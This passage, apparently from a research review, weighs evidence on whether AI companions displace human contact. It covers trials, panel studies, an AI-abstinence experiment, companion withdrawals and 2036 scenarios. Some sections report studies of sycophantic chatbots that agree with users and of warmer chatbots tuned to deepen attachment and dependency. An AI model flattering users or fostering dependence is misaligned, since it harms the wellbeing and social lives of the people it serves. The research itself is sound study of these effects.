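| A mixture: light users | 12% | 30 | 0 | None | None |
| A mixture: heavy users | 3% | 180 | 0.5 | 90 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

In the mixture, users still average 60 minutes a day, but four in five lose no human contact, and the rest lose 90 minutes of it every day. Opposite effects can also cancel out. If half of all users lost 18 minutes and the other half gained 18, the average change would be zero, and a study that reported only the average would show no effect. The split between introverts and extraverts in Pittsburgh suggests that this could happen in practice.

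This simple model counts minutes of human contact without accounting for how close the people are. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less human interaction, but the effect of each lost minute must depend on who would have shared it. The model also assumes a fixed displacement rate, but the rate could rise as companions improve or as fewer people remain available to talk.

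The estimate also leaves out the people users would have talked to. If every lost minute would have been spent one-on-one with a non-user, and that person found no other company, non-users would lose as much in total as users do. The loss would double to 5.4 minutes per adult, and each non-user would lose about 3 minutes a day. A survey comparing users with non-users would then understate the effect, because both groups would have less contact than before.

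## Experiments that give people a companion

There are arguments both that companions increase human contact and that they reduce it. The most direct test is to randomly assign some people a companion and compare them with people who got something else. In these trials, people usually feel less lonely right after a chat, but researchers have found little lasting change over two to four weeks. The size of any benefit depends heavily on what the comparison group did.

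### Relief after a single conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues asked online volunteers to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on one activity. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points (0.25 standard deviations) among people who talked to a chatbot playing a friendly companion, and by 7.1 points (0.24 standard deviations) among people who talked to a human stranger.

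Part of each fall might have happened anyway, so a better estimate subtracts the change in another group. The last two columns below are calculated from the averages and test statistics in the paper.

| Comparison group | Change in its loneliness | Extra relief from the chatbot | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | +4.9 points | 11.7 points | ±4.9 |
| Watching YouTube | −3.1 points | 3.7 points | ±4.7 |
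| Talking to a stranger | −7.1 points | −0.4 points | ±6.7 |

The same 15 minutes with a chatbot look very helpful compared with sitting alone with nothing to do, because sitting alone made people lonelier. The advantage over YouTube is smaller than its margin of error, so the chatbot might be no better than a video. The trial was also too small to show that chatbots and strangers are equally good. Each of those groups had only about 50 people, so either could be better by roughly as much as the benefit itself.

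In a larger experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots that ran on the same model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a warm companion and by 2.1 points after a chat with a formal assistant, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. Loneliness did not fall after a chat with a bot that could only do arithmetic, convert units and help with grammar. People also felt more "heard" by the companion, rating it 71 out of 100 on that measure and the assistant 25. But the researchers had told the assistant to be brief and impersonal, which probably made it colder than ChatGPT usually is, so the real gap between Replika and a general assistant may be smaller.

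*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized studies with 492 people. The AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Companion users know they are talking to software, so experiments with disguised chatbots probably exaggerate what a companion can do.

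### How long the relief lasts

De Freitas and colleagues also had people chat with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Among the 314 who finished, loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points (0.20 standard deviations) during each session. A control group of 362 people only answered the loneliness questions once a day.

The control group's loneliness averaged 35 points on days 2, 3 and 5. On those days the chatbot users averaged 31 points just after their chats, but over the whole week they averaged 37 just before chatting. Most of the relief seems to have worn off by the next session. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups during the week, and no faster among the chatbot users. In a later review, De Freitas also concludes that the relief does not build up from one session to the next.

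Temporary relief from loneliness can be worth having every evening, even if it doesn't change how people answer a questionnaire about their life in general. A more serious concern is that people who rate their loneliness immediately before and after a chat can easily guess what the researchers hope to find, which could bias their ratings.

### Five trials lasting two to four weeks

Two longer trials compared a companion with activities that involved no AI. Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to use Replika or play word games (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025). Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) assigned new students to use a supportive chatbot, text a fellow student or keep a short diary (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026).

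Three larger trials mainly compared chatbots with one another. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), run with OpenAI, varied how people talked to ChatGPT. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to form a relationship with it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim and colleagues) tested chatbots that agreed with users to different degrees.

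| Trial | Participants | Length and use | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks, 10 minutes a day | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| UBC | 296 first-year students | 2 weeks, at least one message a day | Texting a fellow student, or a one-sentence diary | Loneliness fell only among those who texted a student |
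| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks, at least 5 minutes a day | Voice or text, and different topics | Loneliness 0.03 to 0.04 points lower with voice than text, on a scale from 1 to 4 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | A warmer or colder chatbot | Social health 0.04 standard deviations better with the warmer one, not significant |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | An agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no AI | Satisfaction with social life 0.20 standard deviations lower with the agreeable chatbot than the neutral one |

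### Companions compared with games, diaries and people

Guingrich and Graziano's result does not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. Only 155 people finished, about half in each group. A simple comparison of groups that small will often miss an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, and the relief in the short trials was smaller than that.

The comparison group also limits what the trial can show about whether Replika displaces time with friends. Word games fill the same ten minutes as Replika, which helps isolate the effect of conversation. But if either activity takes time away from friends, both groups lose the same amount, so comparing them doesn't show the loss. A group with no task would reveal it, though that comparison would also mix the effect of the chatbot with the effect of having something to do.

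After one and two weeks, however, Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The gap had disappeared by day 21. The early gap might mean that Replika encouraged people to seek others out, or that it left them unsatisfied. Participants answered questions about whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", but the wording didn't specify whether this had to be a person.

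In the UBC trial, a chatbot called Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day did. Sam did ease negative moods, and Li compares it to a painkiller in Hepburn's interview, *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* The interview also covers an analysis of about 2,000 daily conversations, in which Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students showed Sam less empathy than they showed each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. UBC's account gives no effect size, so it isn't clear how much more a human partner helped.

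De Freitas points out that the student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and questions whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li says it did. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, adds that most of the students rarely felt very isolated at the start, so Sam had little loneliness to relieve.

A fellow student also offers more than text messages. About a third of the people in the human pairs exchanged contact details, and a classmate can introduce someone to other people. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with a possible new friend. A user loses a good deal if a companion replaces someone like that, but almost nothing if it replaces a diary.

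Trials tend to report better results for chatbots when the comparison group is given no alternative activity. De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which students with a wellness companion became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university, than students who received nothing. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which some of the 149 participants talked to a chatbot about personal matters every day while the others used AI and the internet as usual. The daily users grew more attached to the chatbot without becoming dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more. In both trials, some of the benefit could have come from having a daily routine.

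### Comparing one chatbot with another

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to type or speak to ChatGPT, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Voice users ended slightly less lonely than text users, and people assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those with a free choice. These differences were all about 0.05 standard deviations or less.

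Even these comparisons don't rest purely on random assignment, because the researchers adjusted them for the time people spent chatting. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and users of the more expressive voice averaged 6.2. Matching people at six minutes a day, for example, therefore compares unusually keen text users with typical voice users.

The most alarming finding in the trial by Fang and colleagues is that people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. Random assignment doesn't support this link, because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond the required five minutes. The researchers adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but an event during the trial, such as losing a job, could have caused both the heavier use and the loneliness.

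Across all participants, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks. No group went without ChatGPT, so the time of year could have caused both changes. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), a paper on how to judge AI by its effect on people's lives, notes that little research of any kind compares using a chatbot with not using one.

Kirk and colleagues controlled their chatbot more precisely, by adding a set of numbers to the model's internal calculations to adjust how warm or distant it was. The trial had more than 2,000 participants, enough to rule out all but small differences. The 95% range for social health, which combined loneliness with social connections, ran from 0.02 standard deviations worse with the warmer versions to 0.10 better. Emotional health did not differ.

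The warmer versions improved people's mood just after each conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage faded. People also found them more engaging, though the gap shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month. But people grew more attached, feeling sadder each week about their conversations ending. This sadness grew more with the warmer versions, which also left people with a stronger wish for AI companionship in future.

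Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. That share is hard to interpret alone, because random variation in weekly answers would put some people in this group anyway. The comparison between versions is more informative, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who had a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one.

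Memory made little difference to most outcomes, including mood, attachment and how engaging people found the chatbot. This is only weak evidence against the idea that better memory will keep people using companions, because a chatbot has little to remember from four weeks of short chats.

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to measuring displacement. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than people who talked to a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). But the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, differing by only 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers chose topics in which agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship, so everyday chats might have less effect.

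Ibrahim and colleagues also included a group without AI, but it answered only the first and last surveys. The researchers measured satisfaction and social time during the weeks between, so these results compare an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one. They don't show whether either is better or worse than no chatbot.

In another of their experiments, 592 people each discussed a personal problem with a chatbot once. Those who used the agreeable version felt 0.26 standard deviations more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. This supports the suggestion that a companion can remove the reason for calling a friend. But the experiment measured this feeling just after the chat, and in the three-week trial the feeling did not lead people to spend less time with others.

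### Who carried on afterwards

Whether people keep using a companion after a trial ends gives some evidence about adoption. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 65 people from each group answered another survey. Of these, 14 Replika users and 40 word-game players had carried on for at least a few days. Only six of the 65 Replika users (9%) were still using it. When the researchers in the UBC trial left the service open for another week, 14% of Sam's users kept chatting, compared with 33% of the human pairs who kept texting.

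If every adult tried Replika for three weeks and 9% carried on, regular use would level off well below the 24% or 25% of adults that the expert panel's medians imply for daily use in 2036. The 9% comes from only 65 people, so the true share could be from about 4% to 19%, and regular use may not be daily. Products will also improve. But the result suggests that giving people a companion is not enough to create a habit, so the panel's forecast looks hard to reach.

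### Older people

The evidence is weakest for older people, who may have the most to gain. Participants averaged about 40 years old in the trials by Fang et al. and De Freitas et al., and 34 in Guingrich and Graziano's. Loneliness fell sharply among older people in the ElliQ pilot, but there was no comparison group, so it's unclear whether ElliQ caused the fall.

Research on robot pets gives mixed results. De Freitas and colleagues cite reviews in which neither robot pets nor animal therapy significantly reduced loneliness, but also studies of older adults with more promising results. Robots that respond to stroking are a poor guide to companions that can hold a conversation. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the UBC trial, thinks companions could help isolated older people, who have fewer other chances to socialize than students do. However, Fang and colleagues found that older participants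 were somewhat more likely to become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. The study could not assign age, so the difference may have another cause, and most participants were of working age.

### People who did not ask for a companion

The main objection to all these trials is that their participants had not sought out a companion. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. About a third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily.

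A trial of the general public could miss a large benefit or harm to the few people who would choose to use a companion every day. If a companion reduced loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations among the 4% of adults who would use one daily, and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect in the trial would be 0.04 × 0.3, or 0.012 standard deviations, which none of these studies could detect.

Some evidence points against such a sharp divide. Guingrich and Graziano found that psychologically vulnerable participants were no more likely than others to report effects on their relationships, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no stronger effects among people with weaker social networks. Hwang and colleagues gave existing companion users an unfamiliar chatbot, and by the third week the users saw it much as they saw their own companion. An assigned chatbot can therefore come to resemble a chosen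 one, at least for people who already like companions.

Participants also spent little time chatting. In Fang and colleagues' trial, they averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, less than a quarter of the 120 minutes Character.AI reports for its active users. If each minute of chatting displaced 0.2 minutes of human contact, 5.3 minutes would reduce contact by about one minute a day. If people's daily social time had a standard deviation of 60 minutes (an invented figure), a trial would need about 58,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that reduction. At 120 minutes of use, the reduction would be 24 minutes a day, and about 100 people in each group would be enough.

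An experiment that lasts a few weeks cannot show whether a user gradually stops making friends. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment was still rising in the final week. Panel studies such as *Living with AI Companions* cover much longer periods.

Defenders of the trials reply, with good reason, that only random assignment removes self-selection, which would remain a problem even in a much longer study of willing users. The trials are good evidence that a few minutes a day with a chatbot does not greatly change the average person's loneliness within a month, but poor evidence about the effects on someone who spends two hours a day with a companion they sought out.

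Researchers could combine the strengths of both approaches by recruiting people who are about to download a companion and making half of them wait three months. But anyone told to wait for Replika could start confiding in ChatGPT instead. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting people who already used AI and paying them to stop.

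## Long-term studies and experiments that take AI away

Two panel studies have followed chatbot users for about a year, much longer than any of the trials. In both, heavier social use of chatbots was associated with more loneliness or less time with other people, but neither could establish that chatbots were the cause. A randomized experiment later took AI away from regular users for two weeks. They became slightly less lonely and saw more people, even though most of them had used AI mainly for work.

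### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, is the broader of the two panels. In four surveys, four months apart, 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia reported how often they had recently used chatbots for social purposes and how emotionally isolated they had felt (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in each survey. This is well above AP-NORC's 16%, probably in part because the panel's definition of social use includes asking a chatbot for advice on life decisions.

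People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He thought they suggested a feedback loop but cautioned against calling it a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more interested in chatbots.

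Small effects in each direction also make a spiral unlikely. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in chatbot use adds 0.1 standard deviations of isolation four months later, and an equal rise in isolation adds 0.1 standard deviations of use (both figures are invented). After eight months, the original rise would have led, through isolation, to only 0.01 standard deviations of extra use. Hedrih reports that the average frequency of social use did not change significantly over the year, whereas a strong spiral would have raised it. This finding also doesn't support forecasts of rapid growth in companionship use, though people who keep answering surveys may have steadier habits than others.

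### How a panel separates the two directions

Researchers usually analyse such data with a cross-lagged panel model, which in its simplest form has two equations:

isolation(next survey) = a × isolation(now) + b × use(now)

use(next survey) = c × use(now) + d × isolation(now)

The coefficient b shows whether, among people who are equally isolated now, heavier chatbot users are more isolated at the next survey. The coefficient d shows whether, among people who use chatbots equally now, the more isolated ones use them more later. If loneliness led people to use chatbots and chatbot use had no effect on loneliness, d would be positive and b would be close to zero.

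In this simple version, a lasting difference between people can look like an effect. A shy person may be lonelier than others and use chatbots more in every survey, and the model may count part of that loneliness as an effect of the chatbot. A stricter version, the random-intercept model, compares each person with their own average. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied it to 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 to 98, surveyed four times over about ten years. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness later (−0.07), while loneliness did not predict later use. This is the opposite of Folk and Dunn's result, but it concerns a technology that connects people with one another.

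As in any panel study, something that changes between surveys could still affect both loneliness and chatbot use. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent. None of these events predicted more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the result. But a list of events can miss gradual changes, such as a slide into depression.

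Adjusting for people's starting scores also works only as well as those scores measure loneliness. Two people who give the same answer may not be equally lonely, and the lonelier one may chat more. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* raises a related objection to the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. A very lonely participant could improve a lot during the trial and still finish lonelier than most others, so heavy use might be a sign of earlier distress. The critique suggests analysing how much each person changed, but people with extreme scores tend to drift back towards the average whatever they do.

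Folk and Dunn's result also depends on how they measured loneliness. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness when they measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatting would not be expected to change. The result could also be due to chance, since the analyses were exploratory and testing more relationships makes it likelier that one will look significant by accident. Fewer than half the participants (979) completed all four surveys.

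The measure of social use may also combine habits with opposite effects. In a separate experiment by Dunn and colleagues, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and they were more likely to have the conversation than those who used AI for something unrelated. Asking a chatbot for that kind of advice and chatting nightly with a virtual boyfriend would both count as social use in the panel.

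Other long-term studies also have mixed results. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly less lonely in the next survey, by about 0.9 points on a scale from 8 to 32 for each standard deviation of support. They also became more socially anxious, which predicted more loneliness. The study measured how supported students felt, so a heavy user who felt no support from chatbots would have scored low on that measure.

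*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts instead of questionnaires. It matched companion users with similar people and compared how the two groups' writing changed over time. Companion users wrote more about other people but also expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching can't account for a crisis that began just before someone tried a companion.

### Character.AI users a year later

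*Living with AI Companions* is more useful for estimating displacement because its participants reported how much time they spent with others. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI between September 2024 and September 2025, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. They measured engagement in three ways: how large a part chatbots played in a person's daily life, whether the person used them for companionship, and how readily the person confided in them.

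| Engagement at follow-up | Link with time spent with people in person | Link with well-being through that time | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06, not significant |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05, not significant |
| Confiding in chatbots | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05, not significant |

The coefficients are standardized, so −0.17 means that someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people in person. People who spent less time with others reported lower well-being, and multiplying the coefficients for these two associations gives the −0.02.

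The researchers conclude that reduced contact mainly explains why engaged users had lower well-being, but they estimate that it explains less than a third of the total, about 0.02 out of 0.07 or 0.08. The remainder is not statistically significant, but that does not show that it is zero.

If time with chatbots and time with people each had a standard deviation of one hour a day (an invented figure), −0.17 would mean about 10 fewer minutes of human contact for each extra hour of chat. That would be a displacement rate of 0.17, far above the 0.04 or 0.05 for older media. The conversion is very rough, partly because the intensity score also includes feelings, such as whether someone would be sorry to lose the chatbots. It would also measure displacement only if the chatbots had caused the difference in contact.

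The study can't show that using Character.AI reduced in-person contact. It measured contact only at follow-up, with a single question that had six possible answers, so there is no way to tell whether any participant's contact had fallen. Engagement, contact and well-being all come from the same survey, so the coefficients would look the same if users had lost touch with friends first, for example after moving to a new city, and then turned to Character.AI.

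Engagement in the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. It predicted engagement at follow-up, which was associated with lower well-being at the time. The researchers also simulated people's use at points between the two surveys, and the link with well-being weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. This pattern would fit unhappy people turning to chatbots, but it would also fit a harm that depends on recent use and fades when people cut back.

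Some evidence suggests that a lack of human contact comes first. Do and colleagues report that the same Stanford group's earlier survey of Character.AI users found that people with smaller offline networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with limited networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. Both findings come from a single point in time, so they can't show which came first either, but they make self-selection a serious explanation.

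About 63% of participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because about 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Nearly everyone still on the site answered again. Compared with the original sample, those who returned had used chatbots less intensely at the start, had lower well-being and were more often single. The researchers adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, which helps only if their model of who drops out is right.

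For the same reason, the raw averages are misleading. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second average covers only the people who returned, who had been less happy to begin with. The drop does not show that a year of Character.AI made people less satisfied.

The follow-up also provides a rare estimate of how many people quit. Of the 439 participants who returned, 108 (25%) no longer used chatbots. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the most intense users were the least likely to return and the least likely to quit. It therefore seems plausible that about 20% of established users stop each year, although many of these participants did not use Character.AI every day. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described the relationship in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217.

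### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues reduced self-selection bias by assigning people at random. Between May and July 2026, they paid 306 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone.

| Outcome | Difference between the two-week and one-day groups, in standard deviations | Statistically significant |
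|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Time spent socializing, from daily reports | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | Yes |
| General well-being two weeks after the experiment | +0.07 | No |

Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly during the experiment either. A difference of 0.10 is small. A randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, calculated from the reported p-value. Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an effect of at least 0.3. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, any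 significant result tends to overestimate it, so the true effect may be below 0.10.

The paper's abstract reports a significant increase in time spent socializing, but the average difference between the groups over the two weeks could have been due to chance. The gap between the groups did grow significantly from day to day. If that growth is real, a longer experiment would find a larger effect, perhaps because people need time to revive old habits or make plans.

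The participants were volunteers who agreed to stop using AI for $40 a week, or about $170 a month, which excluded the people most attached to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought the average US chatbot user would want about $450 a month to stop, and someone who regards a chatbot as a partner would probably want more. The results therefore apply best to regular users who can do without AI fairly easily.

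Payment also affected who finished. People in the two-week group received $80 if they complied, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. The final survey was completed by 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the one-day group. If less lonely people in the one-day group were more likely to drop out, the two-week group would look better by comparison than it should. Zhao and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for the uneven dropout, but they could adjust only for characteristics they had measured. About 19% of those who finished in the two-week group had used AI at some point when they were supposed to abstain, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

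People who give up ChatGPT for a study know they have done so. They may make an effort to see friends, or describe their social lives more favourably because they think the researchers hope for that result. Asking the comparison group to stop using ChatGPT for one day reduced this problem but could not remove it.

The follow-up gives some reason to doubt self-reports. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the other group, by 0.43 standard deviations. ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in time, messages or sessions. The two-week group may have cut back on other assistants, which those records don't cover. But some may also have come to see themselves as having changed, which could affect their answers about loneliness too.

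### Displacement without companionship

Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84% of the participants. During the two weeks, some participants described asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. This suggests that AI can displace human contact even when people don't use it as a companion.

In written answers about their social lives, only 8% of the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 19% described seeking more interaction generally, and 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% noticed little or no change, and a similar share thought their social interactions had improved.

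Stopping AI use had the same effect on loneliness however many minutes a day people had spent on it. If AI displaced contact simply by taking up time, the heaviest users should have gained most. The effect was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking others, though early adopters may also differ from later users in other ways. Either way, a displacement rate per minute may poorly describe what happens when AI replaces a request for help, because the time spent with AI is a weak indicator of how long the replaced conversation would have been.

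The experiment can't rule out a role for companionship, because most participants had used AI socially at least once and the extension blocked social and practical uses together. To separate their effects, researchers would have to block only personal conversations for one group and only practical ones for another, which would be hard to enforce within a single chatbot.

The difference matters for forecasting social effects because far more people use AI for tasks than for company. About 24% of US adults use a chatbot every day. If stopping would make each of them 0.10 standard deviations less lonely, daily chatbot use raises average loneliness among adults by 0.024 standard deviations, which equals about two years of the long-term rise in loneliness among young adults. Daily companionship users are probably about 3% of adults, so each would have to become 0.8 standard deviations lonelier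 to have the same effect on the average. Companions could still be much worse for the people who use them most, but ordinary use of AI assistants could raise loneliness by 2036 even if few people have a companion.

### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

Companies sometimes take companions away without running an experiment. Do and colleagues collected 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed, restricted or closed a companion that people were using. They had enough data to analyse 19, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. To allow for wider shifts in mood, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

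Posts expressing anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts became more common immediately after these changes, and expressions of grief became more intense. The reaction was stronger when the change removed something that had sustained the relationship, as when Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Users could still talk to their companions but could no longer continue an intimate relationship on the same terms. According to research that Do and colleagues summarise, some users felt that the companion was no longer the same individual.

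OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 but kept ChatGPT running. A study of the #Keep4o protest campaign found that people objected partly because they relied on the model for practical tasks and partly because they saw it as an irreplaceable companion, so not all complaints about GPT-4o are signs of attachment. Still, many people described it as a friend, and a newer model in the same app did not console them.

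These reactions are good evidence that some users form strong attachments, even to a general assistant, but they don't show how many users do. People who post in a forum about Replika probably care more about it than those who open it now and then. An upsetting change also gives the most upset users a reason to post more, so the share of distressed posts can rise even if nobody else feels any worse. The software that classified the posts was trained on forums about subjects such as depression and suicide, and it assesses wording rather than a person's condition.

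The way companies handled the changes may also have caused some of the distress. In 20 of the 30 cases, the company did not adequately explain the change in advance, and Replika gave no warning. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they knew beforehand that an AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached.

None of this shows whether the companions had displaced other people, because the strength of an attachment is a poor guide to the state of someone's other relationships. A person can grieve for a dog and have plenty of friends, or have no friends and feel little for a chatbot. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially, three-quarters of them with general assistants. Users with closer bonds to the AI felt much more cared for and connected in that relationship, but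 closeness was only weakly related to how lonely they were in general.

To detect displacement, researchers would need to know whether users saw more of other people after losing a companion, and Reddit posts don't measure that. Some users may find another companion. When the companion app Soulmate closed, many of the 58 users in one study compared the loss to a death and tried to recreate their companion on a different platform. If most people did the same, their human contact would hardly change, even if the companion had displaced a lot of it. The distress on Reddit also doesn't contradict the drop in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found, because their participants had agreed to a temporary break from what was mostly a work tool, whereas many Replika users lost part of a relationship overnight. A user could be miserable for two weeks after such a loss and still be seeing more of their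 friends six months later.

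## Four scenarios for 2036

The four scenarios for American adults in 2036 cover the main combinations of how common AI companions become and whether they increase or reduce human contact. In the first, use levels off early and has little effect. In the second, use becomes common and mostly adds to human contact. In the third, it becomes common and mostly replaces human contact. In the fourth, most users come to no harm, but a small, isolated group withdraws further.

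### Assumptions and results

The shares of adults, minutes of use and displacement rates in this table are assumptions. Multiplying them gives the last two columns, which show the change in human contact in minutes a day.

| Scenario | Adults who use a companion daily (assumed) | Minutes a day (assumed) | Displacement rate (assumed) | Change per user | Change per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
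| Low plateau | 10% | 20 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Wide use that supplements | 25% | 30 | −0.1 | +3 | +0.75 |
| Wide use that displaces | 40% | 60 | 0.3 | −18 | −7.2 |
| Split: most users | 22% | 30 | −0.1 | +3 | +0.66 |
| Split: isolated heavy users | 3% | 180 | 0.25 | −45 | −1.35 |
| Split: all users together | 25% | 48 | 0.06 | −2.8 | −0.7 |

The minutes are in line with the few figures available. Sahandi and Banks studied 467 social users of AI, who averaged 5.5 hours a week, or 47 minutes a day. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and well-being, cites research in which companion users spent nearly four times as long chatting as users of other chatbots. Four times the Chinese average of 6 minutes a day for AI apps would be 24 minutes. The displacement rates are less certain. A rate of 0.05 matches that of older media, but nobody has measured the rate of −0.1.

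The displacement rate matters more than the number of users. If 25% of adults used companions in the third scenario instead of 40%, the loss of socializing per adult would fall from 7.2 minutes a day to 4.5. If the displacement rate were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the loss would fall to 1.2 minutes. If current trends continue, Americans will socialize for about 30 minutes a day in 2036, so a loss of 7.2 minutes would be about a quarter of that.

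In the split scenario, the rate across all users is only 0.06, close to television's, even though 3% of adults, or roughly 8 million people, each lose about 270 hours of contact a year. The assumed rate for these heavy users is lower than the 0.3 in the displacement scenario because isolated people have less contact to lose.

### A plateau at low use

Use would level off near 10% if most people who tried a companion lost interest, dedicated apps kept losing money, and lawsuits and age checks made general assistants more reserved. That would still be more than three times the best guess for daily use today.

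In the model of starting and stopping, higher levels of daily use are much harder to sustain. If 20% of daily users quit each year, 2.2% of non-users would have to start each year to keep daily use at 10%, 6.7% to keep it at 25%, and 13.3% to keep it at 40%. If only 5% of daily users quit each year, 3.3% of non-users starting would be enough to keep it at 40%.

The available evidence on quitting favours the plateau scenario. In one trial, only 9% of people assigned to Replika were still using it four weeks later, and a quarter of the Character.AI users whom researchers reached after a year had stopped using chatbots. The trials also found that a few minutes of daily use had little lasting effect.

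But heavy users are less likely to quit. In *Living with AI Companions*, the odds of still using chatbots a year later nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in initial intensity of use. Using them mainly for companionship made no clear difference. Overall use could therefore stay at 10% while the number of heavy users grew, as casual users left and new ones took their place. Low overall use would mean little harm only if the number of heavy users stayed small.

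### Wide use that mostly supplements human contact

AI companions would add to human contact only if most users had friends or family to turn to, and used the companion when those people were asleep or busy, or to prepare for a difficult conversation. Companies would also have to accept short sessions.

These products already seem harmless for many users. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being, after controlling for whether they used it mainly for companionship. But the intensity score includes pride in using chatbots, and the link did not appear among users who donated their chats. In Pew's survey, almost as many chatbot users thought chatbots helped their relationships as thought they hurt them.

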